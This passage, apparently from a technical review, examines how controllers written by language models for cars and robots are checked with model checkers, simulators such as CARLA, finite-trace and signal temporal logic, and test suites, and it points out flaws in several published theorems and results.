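- □(green traffic light → ◇¬stop), "whenever the light is green, the car eventually does something other than stop"

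If an empty step does not count as an action, the trained right-turn controller breaks "always some action" at its first step, where it only observes the light. It satisfies the rule about green lights, but only because it never performs "stop", so "not stop" is true at every step, even while it waits. For the same reason, it breaks □(¬green traffic light → ◇stop), another of the 15 rules, as soon as the light is red.

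If empty steps and the "observe" and "check" steps all count as "stop", then "always some action" holds. The rule about green lights fails, because the controller stops forever after completing its turn, and the light will eventually be green again. The rule would also fail if cars kept coming from the left without a gap, since the controller would never begin to turn.

The sample module has no end state and chooses an action at every step. It satisfies "always some action" whatever the controller does, because `action` must have one of its four values. The rule about green lights still fails in an unconstrained environment, because a car may be coming from the left at every step.

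| Encoding of the trained right-turn controller | No right turn with a car or pedestrian | Always some action | Green, so eventually not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product as defined, silent steps empty | holds | fails | holds |
| Product as defined, silent steps count as "stop" | holds | holds | fails |
| Sample NuSMV module, unconstrained environment | fails | holds | fails |

Yang and colleagues report that this controller satisfies all the specifications, but none of these encodings gives that result. The controller would satisfy them all if it acted on the current observation, treated silent steps as "stop" and returned to its first step after each turn, and if the road were clear infinitely often. NuSMV can express the last assumption as a fairness constraint, which excludes runs in which a given condition stops recurring. The sample files contain no such constraint. Other researchers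 could reproduce the verdicts if they were reported with the treatment of silent steps and any fairness constraints.

### Repairing a controller that fails

The model checker's counterexample shows the states of the controller and the environment at each step, which can help someone locate the fault. In Yang and colleagues' 2022 paper, a program converts the counterexample into a sequence of propositions and actions, and the user interprets it and changes the prompt to address the cause. GLM2FSA then builds a new controller from the language model's new answer, and the model checker tests it again.

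They also propose a fully automatic method. If the controller fails, the program prompts the language model to break every step into substeps, rebuilds the automaton and repeats the check, until the controller satisfies every specification or reaches a maximum depth set by the user. Since most steps didn't need the extra detail, the program then prunes the automaton. Starting with the deepest layer, it replaces a group of substeps with the original step, checks the specifications again, and restores the substeps if any specification fails.

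The number of steps grows quickly with each level of expansion. Suppose a task has five steps and each step expands into four substeps. The second level then has 20 steps and the third has 80. Pruning the third level takes 20 trials and pruning the second takes another five, and each trial checks every specification again.

Expansion uses the verdict but not the counterexample, so the language model gets no information about what went wrong. It may help when an instruction such as "cross safely" hides a missing check. It is less suited to the right-turn fault, where the controller checks in separate steps and acts on old information. Dividing the steps further can lengthen the gap between looking left and turning, whereas the trained controller succeeds because it combines the checks with the turn. If expansion reaches the maximum depth without success, Yang and colleagues consider the task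 "unrepresentable by an automaton". That doesn't follow, because a correct automaton can exist even if the language model never finds it. The right turn, for example, has one with four states.

The driving study uses its verdicts to train the language model and doesn't repair individual controllers. For failed robot programs, the 2024 study suggests having the user add worked examples to the prompt, or training the language model further on programs that passed.

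*INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) automatically returns the tool's findings to the language model. An algorithm, rather than the language model, synthesises the robot's controller directly from a temporal specification. The specification lists guarantees that the robot will meet as long as certain assumptions about the environment hold. If an assumption turns out to be false while the robot is working, the guarantees lapse, and the language model proposes new skills, which are short movements or manipulations, to let the robot continue.

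In one example, a robot carries a cup between a loading table and an assembly table. The specification assumes that the cup can become empty or full only while on a table, and forbids an empty cup in the region around the assembly table. The cup then becomes empty while the robot is carrying it towards that region. A suitable new skill takes the robot back to the loading table, where it can put the cup down and wait for someone to refill it.

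INPROVF first uses a language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, to describe the abstract model and the existing controller in plain English. It then prompts for new skills in a fixed format, supplying these descriptions, the task specification and the violated assumption. A program checks the format, adds the skills to the specification and relaxes the assumption to permit the event that occurred. The tool Slugs then checks whether the new specification is realizable, which means that some controller can meet the guarantees against every behaviour that the assumptions still allow. This check is broader than NuSMV's, which covers a single, fixed controller.

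If no such controller exists, the environment has a counterstrategy, a way of behaving that defeats every controller. INPROVF searches the counterstrategy for two patterns. The first is a state where the robot has no permitted next move, which indicates a violated safety constraint. INPROVF then reports the responsible skill to the language model, for instance one that drives the robot's base into a region containing a traffic cone. The second is a group of states that the robot can't leave and in which it never reaches one of its goals, which indicates a liveness failure. INPROVF then reports the unmet goal.

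Meng and colleagues tested the system on 12 violated assumptions in four settings: a factory, a larger version of the factory, an apartment where a robot does laundry, and an emergency room patrolled by a swarm of robots. They tested each violation in three runs, with up to five rounds of feedback per run.

| Version | Success rate | Successful runs out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 97.22% | 35 |
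| Without feedback from the counterstrategy | 72.22% | 26 |
| Without the plain-English descriptions | 55.56% | 20 |

The plain-English descriptions made a larger difference than the feedback. Repeated attempts succeeded in 26 runs even without feedback, so the language model often didn't need an explanation of why its last attempt had failed.

Meng and colleagues also compared INPROVF with their earlier repair method, which doesn't use a language model. In the small factory, which has 37 variables, INPROVF took 92 seconds on average and the older method took 144. In the other settings, with 64 to 79 variables, the older method never finished within 3,000 seconds. When they removed the limit for one case, it ran for more than five hours before the computer ran out of memory. They caution that the comparison may not be fair, because the older method ran on ordinary processors with unoptimised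 code, while the language model benefited from graphics processors and extensive engineering. Twelve violations is also a small sample, and no standard benchmark exists for this task.

The formal check guarantees that an accepted repair works in the abstract model, no matter how the language model produced it, but not that the arm or the wheels can carry out the new skill.

### Joining verified plans

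A robot often performs several plans in a row, such as going straight, turning left and making a U-turn. Ten plans can form 100,000 different sequences of five, so it would be useful to verify each plan once and then join them freely. In their 2024 study, Yang and colleagues offer a theorem to justify this. It applies to safety properties and has two assumptions:

- Each plan satisfies the property on its own.
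- Take any finite trace that doesn't violate the property. Add the label of the state in which the first plan ends, then the label of the state in which the second begins. The longer trace must not violate the property either.

The theorem concludes that the joined plan satisfies the property, and an induction extends the result to any number of plans.

The theorem is false as stated. One counterexample uses the rule □(p → □¬q), "once p, never q", which can depend on events far in the past. For a hospital robot, p could be "in the isolation ward" and q "in the kitchen". The first plan takes the robot into the ward. The second takes it along a corridor, r, and then into the kitchen.

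| Part | Trace | "Once p, never q" |
|---|---|---|
| First plan alone | p, p, p, … | holds, because q never occurs |
| Second plan alone | r, q, q, … | holds, because p never occurs |
| Joining step | p, r | holds |
| Joined plan | p, r, q, … | fails |

Both assumptions hold here. Each plan satisfies the rule on its own, and adding p and then r to a trace that obeys the rule can't cause a violation, because neither label contains q. But the joined plan takes the robot from the ward to the kitchen.

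The error is in the last step of the proof. Yang and colleagues show that the trace contains no violation up to and including the joining step, and that the rest of the second plan's trace, taken by itself, contains none either. They conclude that the whole trace contains none, but the proof doesn't exclude a violation that begins in the first plan and ends in the second, after the joining step.

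The theorem does hold for rules whose violations are always visible in a single step or in two neighbouring steps. Any two neighbouring steps of the joined trace lie within the first plan, within the second or across the join, and the assumptions cover all three cases. The rules in the 2024 study are all of this kind. Most have the form □(a → ○¬b), such as □(pedestrian → ○¬publish velocity). Exe2FSA also gives every automaton an initial state without an action. If b is an action, the second plan can't perform it at its first step, so the join can't break such a rule. The joined driving plans that Yang and colleagues ran on their outdoor robot therefore satisfy these rules in the abstract model.

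The second assumption is also stricter than it needs to be, since it covers every trace that obeys the rule, including traces that the first plan can't produce. Suppose the first plan ends in a state labelled "publish velocity". A trace consisting only of "pedestrian" obeys the rule, but adding "publish velocity" to it breaks the rule. The assumption then fails, even if the plan always stops for pedestrians. Limiting the assumption to traces that the first plan can produce would remove this problem.

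If a rule depends on earlier events, the check must carry some memory from one plan to the next. For the hospital robot, this can be a single yes-or-no value that records whether the robot has been in the ward. The model checker can check each plan twice, once for each starting value, and also determine whether the plan can change the value from "no" to "yes". The plan that visits the kitchen passes if the starting value is "no" and fails if it is "yes", so the robot may run that plan only if no earlier plan could have taken it into the ward. Ten plans require 20 checks of the rule, whereas checking every sequence of five plans would require 100,000.

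## How is a controller checked in a detailed simulator?

A right turn takes one step in an abstract model but several seconds in the driving simulator CARLA. Vehicles in CARLA also differ in mass and braking power, and carry simulated cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light). The simulator check can use the same formulas as the abstract check, but someone has to decide which distances and speeds make each proposition true.

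### From a running simulation to a trace

To check the right-turn controller, a test program places the car and the other road users on a map and starts the controller in its first state. It then repeats four operations:

1. It reads the positions and speeds of vehicles and pedestrians, and the colour of the lights, from the simulator.
2. It converts them into propositions, such as "green traffic light" and "car from left".
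3. It passes the propositions to the controller, which takes a transition and returns an action.
4. It records the propositions and the action as one row of the trace. A lower-level program turns the action into steering, throttle and braking while the simulator advances to the next time step.

The run ends when the car finishes its task or the trace reaches a maximum of N rows. The test program then evaluates each formula on the trace. Yang and colleagues propose this method for systems that are hard to model as an automaton. They ran each controller several times in CARLA and reported the percentage of traces that satisfied each of five rules.

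The conversion in operation 2 is a labelling function, which assigns each state of the world the set of propositions that are true in it. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains that such a function groups states that have identical labels, so a state with a car 5 metres away may be grouped with one where the car is 25 metres away.

Some labels are easy to compute. *LogicGuard* (2025), which checks a language-model agent's actions in a simulated household, generates the proposition that an object is in the robot's hand whenever the simulator lists the hand as holding it. "Car from left" is harder to compute because the programmer has to decide which stretch of road counts as the left, how close the car must be, and whether a parked car counts.

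Suppose "car from left" means a moving car within 30 metres of the junction, a car approaches from the left at 12 metres per second, and a right turn takes three seconds. If the car is 33 metres away, the controller detects no car and begins to turn. The car passes the 30-metre mark a quarter of a second later and reaches the junction after 2.75 seconds, before the turn is complete. The trace satisfies the rule against turning right with a car coming from the left if the test program records "turn right" only when the controller selects it, but violates the rule if the program records the action for as long as the turn lasts.

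A poor threshold can cause errors in both the controller and the check, because the controller acts on the same proposition that the rule uses. For example, lowering the threshold to 10 metres makes the car turn in front of closer traffic and also makes the rule more lenient. A measurement that the controller doesn't use, such as the output of a collision sensor, can reveal the problem.

The sampling interval, the simulated time between two rows, has a similar influence. A car moving at 12 metres per second covers 12 metres between rows if the interval is one second, and 0.6 metres if it is 0.05 seconds. A pedestrian who crosses a narrow zone between two rows never appears in the trace. The interval also changes the meaning of "next". A rule that the car must stop now or at the next step allows it one second with the longer interval and 0.05 seconds with the shorter one. Yang and colleagues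 give no distance thresholds, sampling interval or value of N for their CARLA runs, so another group could not reproduce their traces from the paper.

The test program can also read exact positions from the simulator, whereas a car on the road has to infer them from its sensors. Exact positions suit the trace, because the rules concern what actually happened, but they hide perception errors if the controller uses them as input. Yang and colleagues took the propositions from CARLA's output and tested a vision model separately on still images, so their traces can't show what the car would do if the vision model missed a pedestrian. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) writes each specification for a simulated car twice, once over the car's true state and once over embeddings, which are numerical summaries of its camera images. It can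 then measure how often the two verdicts differ.

### When the recording ends

A finite run can show that a controller violates "never turn right with a pedestrian at the right", but not that it violates a liveness property such as "eventually stop", because the car might still stop after the run ends. Two of the five rules that Yang and colleagues tested in CARLA are liveness properties. One requires the car to eventually stop after seeing a pedestrian, and the other requires the same after a stop sign. The paper doesn't specify how they scored a run that ended before the car had stopped.

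Here is an invented recording of a car that brakes for a pedestrian standing in the road:

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Gap to the pedestrian (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 22 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

The gap must always exceed 2 metres, and the car must eventually stop, which here means a speed below 0.5 metres per second.

Finite-trace logic (LTLf) treats the recording as complete. The gap exceeds 2 metres in every row, so the first requirement holds. No row has a speed below 0.5, so the second fails. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) uses this logic for CARLA runs because a program can convert each formula into a finite automaton that reads the trace row by row. For "eventually stop", the automaton has two states, "not yet" and "done". It moves to "done" at the first row in which the car has stopped and remains there. The trace satisfies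 the formula if the automaton ends in "done".

These verdicts depend on when the recording stops. With one more second of recording, the car might have stopped safely, or it might have rolled to within 1.5 metres of the pedestrian. If a pedestrian appears in the last row, the car violates the rule □(pedestrian → ◇stop) unless it has stopped by that row. On a finite trace, the formula □◇p, "p is true infinitely often", is true exactly when p is true in the last row. An assumption that the road is clear infinitely often therefore only requires the road to be clear in the last row.

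Another remedy is to add a third verdict. The checker returns "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, "violated" if no continuation does, and "undecided" otherwise. Both requirements are undecided on the recording above, because more rows could violate the first or satisfy the second. The pedestrian rule is undecided on every finite trace, because another pedestrian may always appear later and the car may or may not stop. The third verdict avoids a false conclusion, but it leaves the tester with no passes or failures to count for such a rule.

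A deadline makes the requirement decidable. Signal temporal logic (STL) puts time limits on its operators and applies them to measured quantities instead of true-or-false propositions. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), for instance, uses the distance along a lane from the front of the tested car to the rear of another vehicle. The time limits are in seconds, so changing the sampling interval doesn't change the intended deadline, although the program rounds it to a whole number of steps.

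STL also gives a numerical margin, which is positive if the formula holds and negative if it fails. For "gap > 2", the margin in each row is the gap minus 2. "Always" takes the smallest margin in its time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. The smallest gap over the four seconds of the recording is 2.5 metres, so the margin for the gap is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 metres. The lowest speed is 1 metre per second, so the margin for stopping is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 metres per second.

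| Method | Gap always above 2 m | Car eventually stops |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-trace logic | holds | fails |
| Three verdicts | undecided | undecided |
| STL with a limit of 4 s | holds by 0.5 m | fails by 0.5 m/s |

If the deadline were six seconds, this recording would be too short to show a failure. The tester therefore also uses the deadline to decide how long to run the simulator.

### Choosing the scenarios

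A run tests a rule only if the situation the rule covers arises. For example, Saha and colleagues use a specification for overtaking a bicycle. If the car starts a safe distance behind the bicycle and later gets in front, the car must keep a safe distance until it is in front. A car that stays behind the bicycle for the whole run satisfies this rule, but the run provides no evidence about how the car overtakes.

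The simplest way to choose scenarios is at random. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) do this for neural network controllers for a quadrotor and a cart that balances a pole. They define a scenario as a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, such as sensor noise or a push. They sample new scenarios until they find a violation or have enough successful runs to bound the probability of one. When a scenario causes a violation, they add it to the training set and train the controller again. The bound applies only to a fixed time horizon and the distribution they sampled from, so it doesn't cover gusts of wind if that distribution contains none.

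Random sampling can take a long time to reach a rare failure. Falsification instead searches for one, and the STL margin can guide the search. Suppose the car in the recording always brakes at the same times, and only the pedestrian's starting distance changes. At 30 metres, the margin for the gap is 8.5 metres. At 25 metres, it is 3.5 metres. Both runs pass, but the margin is falling, so the search program tries shorter distances and finds a violation once the starting distance drops below 21.5 metres. In a real simulator, the margin may rise and fall unpredictably as several parameters change, so the search can miss failing cases. The failure rate among the runs it tries also doesn't estimate how often failures happen on the road, because the program favours difficult runs.

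Scenarios can also come from the specification. STADA takes the condition part of a rule, such as "behind the bicycle now and in front of it later", and lists the ways of meeting it. For example, it splits "a car on the left or behind" into three cases: only on the left, only behind, or both. For each case, it builds a starting scene, plans varied routes for all the vehicles and runs them in CARLA. It can set the tested car's route but cannot control how it drives, so it speeds up the other vehicles when they fall behind and slows them down when they pull ahead. This keeps them close enough for the situation to arise.

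Saha and colleagues compared STADA with three other scenario generators on two driving agents. On the finest of their three coverage measures, STADA covered more than twice as many distinct cases as the best alternative, and it matched that alternative's coverage with a sixth of the simulations. Coverage measures which situations the runs reached, so a generator can double it without finding any additional violations.

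### Scenarios from a model checker

The VIVAS framework uses an abstract model to decide what to simulate. *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, 2025) applies it to four driving agents in CARLA: Interfuser, TCP, TF++ WP Ensemble and LAV. All four are neural networks that drive from camera images, and three also use lidar. VIVAS treats the driver as a black box, so it could also test a controller built from a language model's answer, although none of these agents is a language model.

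The abstract model, written for nuXmv, describes a three-lane highway with the tested car in the middle lane and two other cars. Each step lasts one second. The other cars may accelerate, brake and change lanes freely within physical limits, but may not crash. A grid of eight cells surrounds the tested car, and the size of the front cells depends on the car's braking distance. At 5 metres per second, for example, another car counts as "ahead on the left" if it is in the left lane and between about 9.7 and 23.7 metres ahead.

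A scenario specifies which cells the two cars must occupy at one moment and at a later one. To generate it, VIVAS has the model checker try to prove that this sequence can never happen. If it can happen, the counterexample shows how the cars would move. Two cars, two moments and eight cells give 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations, from which Goyal and colleagues selected 144. The model checker found 142 of these within its limit of 1,000 seconds each, and the other two within 1,300 seconds.

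VIVAS then translates each counterexample into driving instructions for the two other cars in CARLA, such as "drive straight at 3 metres per second for 2.6 metres, then change lanes". The tested agent receives only a starting point and a destination 200 metres ahead. Goyal and colleagues ran each of the 144 scenarios in four kinds of weather and with three starting positions for the other cars (level with the agent, 4 metres behind it and 4 metres ahead), which gives 1,728 runs per agent. A run took five to ten minutes on average, depending on the agent, so one agent's runs would take six to twelve days on a single machine.

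After each run, a monitor checks the formulas ◇goal ("the agent eventually reaches its destination") and □¬crash ("the agent never crashes"). A run ends after 100 seconds of simulated time, so the first formula effectively has a deadline. The second covers only crashes into a vehicle in front. The monitor also converts the cars' recorded positions back into grid cells to check whether the intended scenario took place. For this check, Goyal and colleagues extended each cell by 3 metres at both ends, because vehicles are points in the abstract model but have length in CARLA.

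Each run may or may not follow the scenario, and may or may not satisfy the formulas, so there are four possible outcomes. The check is meant to find runs that follow the scenario but violate the formulas. A run that departs from the scenario may mean that the abstract model needs revision.

| Agent | Runs with a crash | Runs that missed the destination | Runs that followed the scenario | Of these, with a crash | Scenarios reproduced at least once |
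|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 253 | 229 | 816 | 81 | 90 of 144 |
| TCP | 19 | 1,020 | 235 | 1 | 64 of 144 |
| TF++ WP Ensemble | 228 | 230 | 610 | 85 | 86 of 144 |
| LAV | 222 | 743 | 231 | 18 | 35 of 144 |

TCP had the fewest crashes, with 19 in 1,728 runs, but it stopped whenever another vehicle approached in a neighbouring lane, and it missed its destination in 59% of its runs. Interfuser crashed but still reached its destination in 194 runs. Finding both problems required both formulas. A missed destination isn't always the agent's fault, because other cars sometimes stopped in front of it and none of the agents overtakes.

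Even Interfuser followed the intended scenario in fewer than half of its runs. One reason is that its speed varied by up to 1 metre per second, while the abstract model assumes a constant cruising speed. The other cars followed fixed instructions, so they couldn't adjust and sometimes failed to reach the right cell. CARLA's vehicles also braked at up to 15 metres per second squared, compared with 4.6 in the model. Of Interfuser's 253 crashes, 172 happened in runs that had departed from the scenario. These are still crashes, but they didn't test the situations that the model checker chose.

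The starting positions had a larger effect than the weather. Interfuser crashed 160 times when the other cars started 4 metres behind it, 55 times when they started level with it and 38 times when they started ahead. Cars that started behind cut into its lane at closer range. Across the weather conditions, its crashes ranged from 55 at sunset to 69 at clear noon, which Goyal and colleagues had considered ideal. Weather in CARLA affects only the camera images and rain doesn't make the road slippery, so these runs can't show whether an agent brakes early enough on a wet road.

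The simulator revealed a crash that doesn't occur in the abstract model, where the tested car perceives everything perfectly and brakes in time. In rain at night, one car moved from the left into the lane ahead of Interfuser while another cut in close from the right. With the second car already in the lane, Interfuser still had its throttle at 0.75 and its brake at zero, and it braked only after the collision. The same scenario didn't lead to a crash in the other three kinds of weather.

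### Testing and repairing robot programs

A simulator can also give feedback to the language model that writes the controller. In *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller*, Tripathi, Akbarian Bafghi and Raissi (2026) asked language models to write Python programs that drive a two-wheeled robot past fixed obstacles to a goal. One task used a two-dimensional map, and the other used Webots, a 3D robot simulator with realistic physics.

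They wrote the requirements as a suite of automated tests instead of temporal formulas. The tests fall into three groups:

- Static tests inspect the code without running the robot. They require certain constants and functions, and ban certain libraries, such as scipy.
- Component tests check individual parts of the program. For instance, every point on a planned path must be free of obstacles.
- End-to-end tests run the whole program. On the 2D map, the robot must reduce its distance to the goal by at least 30% within 400 steps, and come within 20 pixels of the goal within 2,500 steps without a collision.

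The end-to-end tests amount to "eventually" with a deadline and "always no collision", so every finished run gives a definite verdict.

If a program fails, a second language model, GPT-4o, receives the test report and edits the code. If the edited program also fails, GPT-4o adds new rules to the prompt, and the first model writes a new program. Tripathi and colleagues ran this procedure five times for each language model and task, with up to 20 iterations per run. All 50 runs produced a program that passed every test.

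| Language model | 2D map: programs that passed | 2D map: iteration by which all five runs had passed | Webots: programs that passed | Webots: iteration by which all five runs had passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 15 | 21% | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 7 | 35% | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 5 | 39% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 5 | 62% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 6 | 71% | 2 |

The paper labels both the 71% and the 62% "Claude-Opus-5.2", which is not among the models it tested, but the correct models can be inferred from its other results. Three of the Webots runs with Opus 4.5 passed in the first iteration and the other two in the second, which gives five passes in seven iterations, or 71%. The 62% then belongs to Sonnet 4.5.

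Every run succeeded and stopped at its first success, so the percentage is five runs divided by the total number of iterations. A figure of 45% means that a run needed about 2.2 iterations on average, not that the finished robot reaches its goal 45% of the time.

Repair made the largest difference for the weaker models. In the first iteration on the 2D map, no run with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 passed. Two of five runs passed with GPT-5.2 and with Opus 4.5, and three of five passed with Sonnet 4.5.

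The published log of one GPT-5.2 run shows how the repair worked. With the first program, which used scipy, the robot got no closer to the goal than 102.5 pixels. After GPT-4o edited the program, the robot got no closer than 199.9 pixels. It had no collisions in either case. GPT-4o then added rules to the prompt, including one that a robot making no progress for 25 steps must spend 40 steps trying to free itself. The next program failed only the static tests, and one further edit fixed it.

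The experiments by Tripathi and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that the resulting controllers can go directly onto a robot. Each task used a single fixed arena, and the language model that wrote the Webots programs received the file with the positions of all the obstacles. The programs were repaired and scored on the same tests, and the paper reports no trial of a finished program in a different arena. The Webots prompt also calls for a program that steers by the robot's true position and orientation, which it reads from the simulator. A physical robot would have to estimate both from its sensors, and the tests include no errors in those estimates.

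## When does a result from the abstract model hold in the simulator or in the real world?

A verdict about a model is useful only if it carries over to the system that the model describes. In the appendix to the driving study, Yang and colleagues offer a theorem about when it does. By their definition, a model M captures "complete information" from a system S if M contains every transition (σ, ¬σ) that S allows, where σ is any proposition or action. For example, if the real light can change from green to not green, the light in the model must be able to do so too. The theorem states that for such a model,

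M ⊗ C ⊨ Φ ⟹ G(C, S) ⊨ Φ.

If the controller C satisfies the rule Φ in every run of the model, then G(C, S) also satisfies Φ. Here G(C, S) is a sequence of at most N steps, recorded while the controller operates in the system S, which can be a simulator or a real car. A recorded sequence that violates Φ would be a counterexample in the model too, so a controller that satisfies Φ in the model can't produce one.

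### Gaps in the theorem

The proof assumes that the model can reproduce the recorded sequence, but the definition doesn't guarantee this. The definition considers one proposition at a time, while a rule can depend on how several of them change together. The study's own traffic light model is an example. Its transitions are listed backwards, both in the preprint by Yang and colleagues and in the published paper. Every colour still switches on and off, so the model meets the definition of capturing complete information from the real light, even though it contains none of the real light's three steps.

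An example controller has two states, "waiting" and "committed", and starts in "waiting". There, it stops on red and goes on green, staying in "waiting" in both cases. On yellow, it goes and moves to "committed". In "committed", it goes whatever the colour and returns to "waiting". The rule is □(red → ¬go), which means the controller must never go on red.

| Step | Light in the backwards model | Action | Real light | Action |
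|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yellow | go | yellow | go |
| 1 | green | go | red | go |
| 2 | red | stop | green | go |

Yellow always leads to green in the backwards model, so the controller satisfies the rule in every run. At the real light, yellow leads to red, so the controller runs a red light after every yellow.

A sound version of the theorem has to link whole situations instead of single propositions. It must pair each situation in the system, including every situation in which the system can start, with one or more model states that have the same label. If the system can move from situation s to situation s′, every partner of s needs a transition to some partner of s′. Computer scientists call this pairing a simulation relation, although it has nothing to do with simulators. The model can then follow any recorded run one step at a time, and the controller, which receives the same inputs,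 can take the same actions. A recorded violation of a safety rule therefore also appears in the product automaton. The product must also always be able to take another step, because the check covers only infinite runs.

If the model has one state for each combination of propositions, the condition is that it must have a transition from one combination to another whenever the second can follow the first in the system. This includes self-transitions, where a combination follows itself, such as when a light stays red. The definition by Yang and colleagues doesn't require self-transitions, because nothing changes from σ to ¬σ.

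Even with a perfect model, a run can satisfy an "eventually" rule while a recording of its first N steps breaks it, for instance because a pedestrian appears in the last row. The proof does not handle this case, so the theorem should cover only rules that a finite trace can refute, including "eventually" rules with a deadline. For rules without a deadline, the proof can carry over to endless runs of the system, but not to recordings. Any fairness constraint in the model, such as the road being clear infinitely often, must then hold in the system too.

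The theorem also assumes perfect sensing, since the controller in the product automaton always receives the true propositions. The modeller could represent sensing errors with two versions of every proposition, one for the truth and one for what the car detects. This would turn the ten driving propositions into twenty, and the 1,024 combinations into 1,048,576. If detection could fail at any step, no controller that ever turns right would satisfy the right-turn rule, because it might overlook a car every time. The modeller therefore has to limit the errors, for example by capping the number of steps for which the car can overlook an approaching vehicle, and then show that the real sensors stay within that limit.

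Yang and colleagues suggest using recorded runs to check whether a model has captured complete information. With the corrected condition, a program can do this by taking each pair of neighbouring rows in a run and looking it up in the model. A single missing pair proves that the model is incomplete and shows which transition to add. But a model can pass many such tests and still lack a transition that matters, because a run of 1,000 steps contains only 999 pairs and the driving vocabulary has more than a million possible ones.

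### What each kind of world model can miss

The fully connected model that Yang and colleagues mention as a conservative alternative is an over-approximation, so it allows everything the system can do, and possibly more. Computation shouldn't be the main obstacle to verifying it for a vocabulary of this size, although they warn about how much is needed. Their sample NuSMV files already leave nine environment variables free, which gives 512 combinations, or 2,048 states with the four possible actions. That is small for a model checker that represents sets of states as formulas instead of listing them.

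False alarms are the bigger problem. For example, a careful controller fails any rule that it must eventually turn, because the model allows cars to keep coming forever. The model also no longer helps a controller satisfy rules of the form □(a → ¬b), where a describes the surroundings and b is an action. A controller satisfies such a rule exactly when none of its reachable transitions performs b under a condition compatible with a. Every transition that turns the car must therefore itself check for everything the rule mentions. The trained right-turn controller meets this standard for the right-turn rule.

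Deleting transitions removes false alarms, but each deletion assumes that the transition can't happen in the real world. If that assumption is wrong, the tool may prove that a dangerous controller is safe. A simulator avoids some of these assumptions because it computes speeds and distances, but it covers only the runs that someone tries. Its physics, sensors and other drivers may also differ from the real ones.

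| World model | If the controller passes | If the controller fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected abstract model | The rule holds in the system, as long as sensing and actions work as modelled | The failing run may be impossible in the system |
| Trimmed abstract model | The rule holds under the same condition, but only if no transition that matters is missing | The failing run may still be impossible, because trimming rarely removes every impossible sequence |
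| Simulator | The rule held in the runs tried | The failure may come from an error in the simulator |

### Turning left on a green arrow

The left-turn example in the driving study shows how much a result can depend on a trimmed model. The trained controller turns left whenever the left-turn light is green, without checking for cars or pedestrians. Yet it reportedly satisfies all 15 rules, including □(car from left → ¬(turn left ∨ turn right)).

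A controller that never checks for cars can obey this rule only if no car comes from the left in the model. The model of the left-turn signal has three states: the light is not green, the light is not green and there is an oncoming car or a pedestrian at the left, and the light is green. The proposition "car from left" appears in none of them, so it is false throughout the model and the rule holds vacuously. A controller that turned left at every step, whatever the light, would also satisfy the rule.

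The model also removes the other hazards for this controller, because oncoming cars and pedestrians appear only while the light is not green. This assumes that everyone else obeys the signals, which is usually reasonable because a green arrow normally means that conflicting traffic has a red light. Human drivers assume the same. But someone may run the red light, or an oncoming car may still be crossing the junction when the arrow turns green. The untrained controller would wait for that car to clear, whereas the trained one would turn in front of it.

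Training did not reward this caution. In the abstract model, an oncoming car is never present while the arrow is green, so a controller can't satisfy more rules by looking for one. The extra check even counted against the untrained controller, because the light could change while the car waited. A better repair would have been to check the light and the traffic in the same step as the turn.

Adding one state to the model, in which the arrow is green and a car is coming from the left, would change the trained controller's result from pass to fail. The sample NuSMV file allows this combination because it leaves both variables free. Working through the file by hand shows that the controller breaks the rule in that state, whether the turn happens in the same step as the observation or in the next one.

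The modeller could instead write the assumption into the specification:

□(green left-turn light → ¬car from left) → □(car from left → ¬turn left).

If the observation and the turn happen in the same step, the trained controller satisfies this formula even in a fully connected model. The result then depends explicitly on how other drivers behave. Engineers can test this condition separately in traffic recordings, or have the car monitor it while driving.

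### Abstractions computed from equations of motion

People decided by judgement which transitions to include in the driving models. Symbolic control, also called abstraction-based control, computes the transitions from equations that describe how the system moves. Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications*, describe the classical method, which has four steps:

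1. Divide the possible states, such as positions and orientations, into a grid of cells, and choose a finite set of inputs, such as speeds and steering angles.
2. For each cell and input, compute a region that contains every state the system could reach from anywhere in that cell. Add a transition to every cell that this region touches.
3. Search for a controller that reaches the target and avoids the obstacles, whichever of these transitions occur.
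4. While the system is running, find the cell that contains its current state and apply the input that the controller chose for that cell.

Suppose a cart moves along a track divided into one-metre cells, and the input "forward" moves it by between 0.8 and 1.2 metres. From the cell between 3 and 4 metres, the cart can end up anywhere between 3.8 and 5.2 metres. The model therefore has transitions to three cells, the last of which runs from 5 to 6 metres. If that cell contains an obstacle, the controller cannot use "forward", although a cart starting at 3.2 metres would be safe. With half-metre cells, the controller can use "forward" between 3 and 3.5 metres, because the cart then stops at 4.7 metres at the latest, but it still cannot do so between 3.5 and 4 metres.

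The model includes every movement that the equations allow, so the controller's guarantee holds for any system that obeys those equations. Bayat and colleagues call this condition "the assumption of sound abstraction". The guarantee holds for the physical machine only if the equations describe that machine.

Smaller cells reduce false alarms, but the computation required grows quickly as the cells shrink. Bayat and colleagues use a bicycle model with three state variables, two for position and one for orientation. In one of their example environments, which measures 8 by 5 units, a grid with cells 0.2 wide in each dimension would have about 35,000 cells. Halving the width would give about 283,000. With six state variables, halving the width multiplies the number of cells by 64. *Dionysos.jl* (2024), the paper on the software that Bayat and colleagues use, gives these limits of scale as the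 reason abstraction-based methods had not yet succeeded in robotics.

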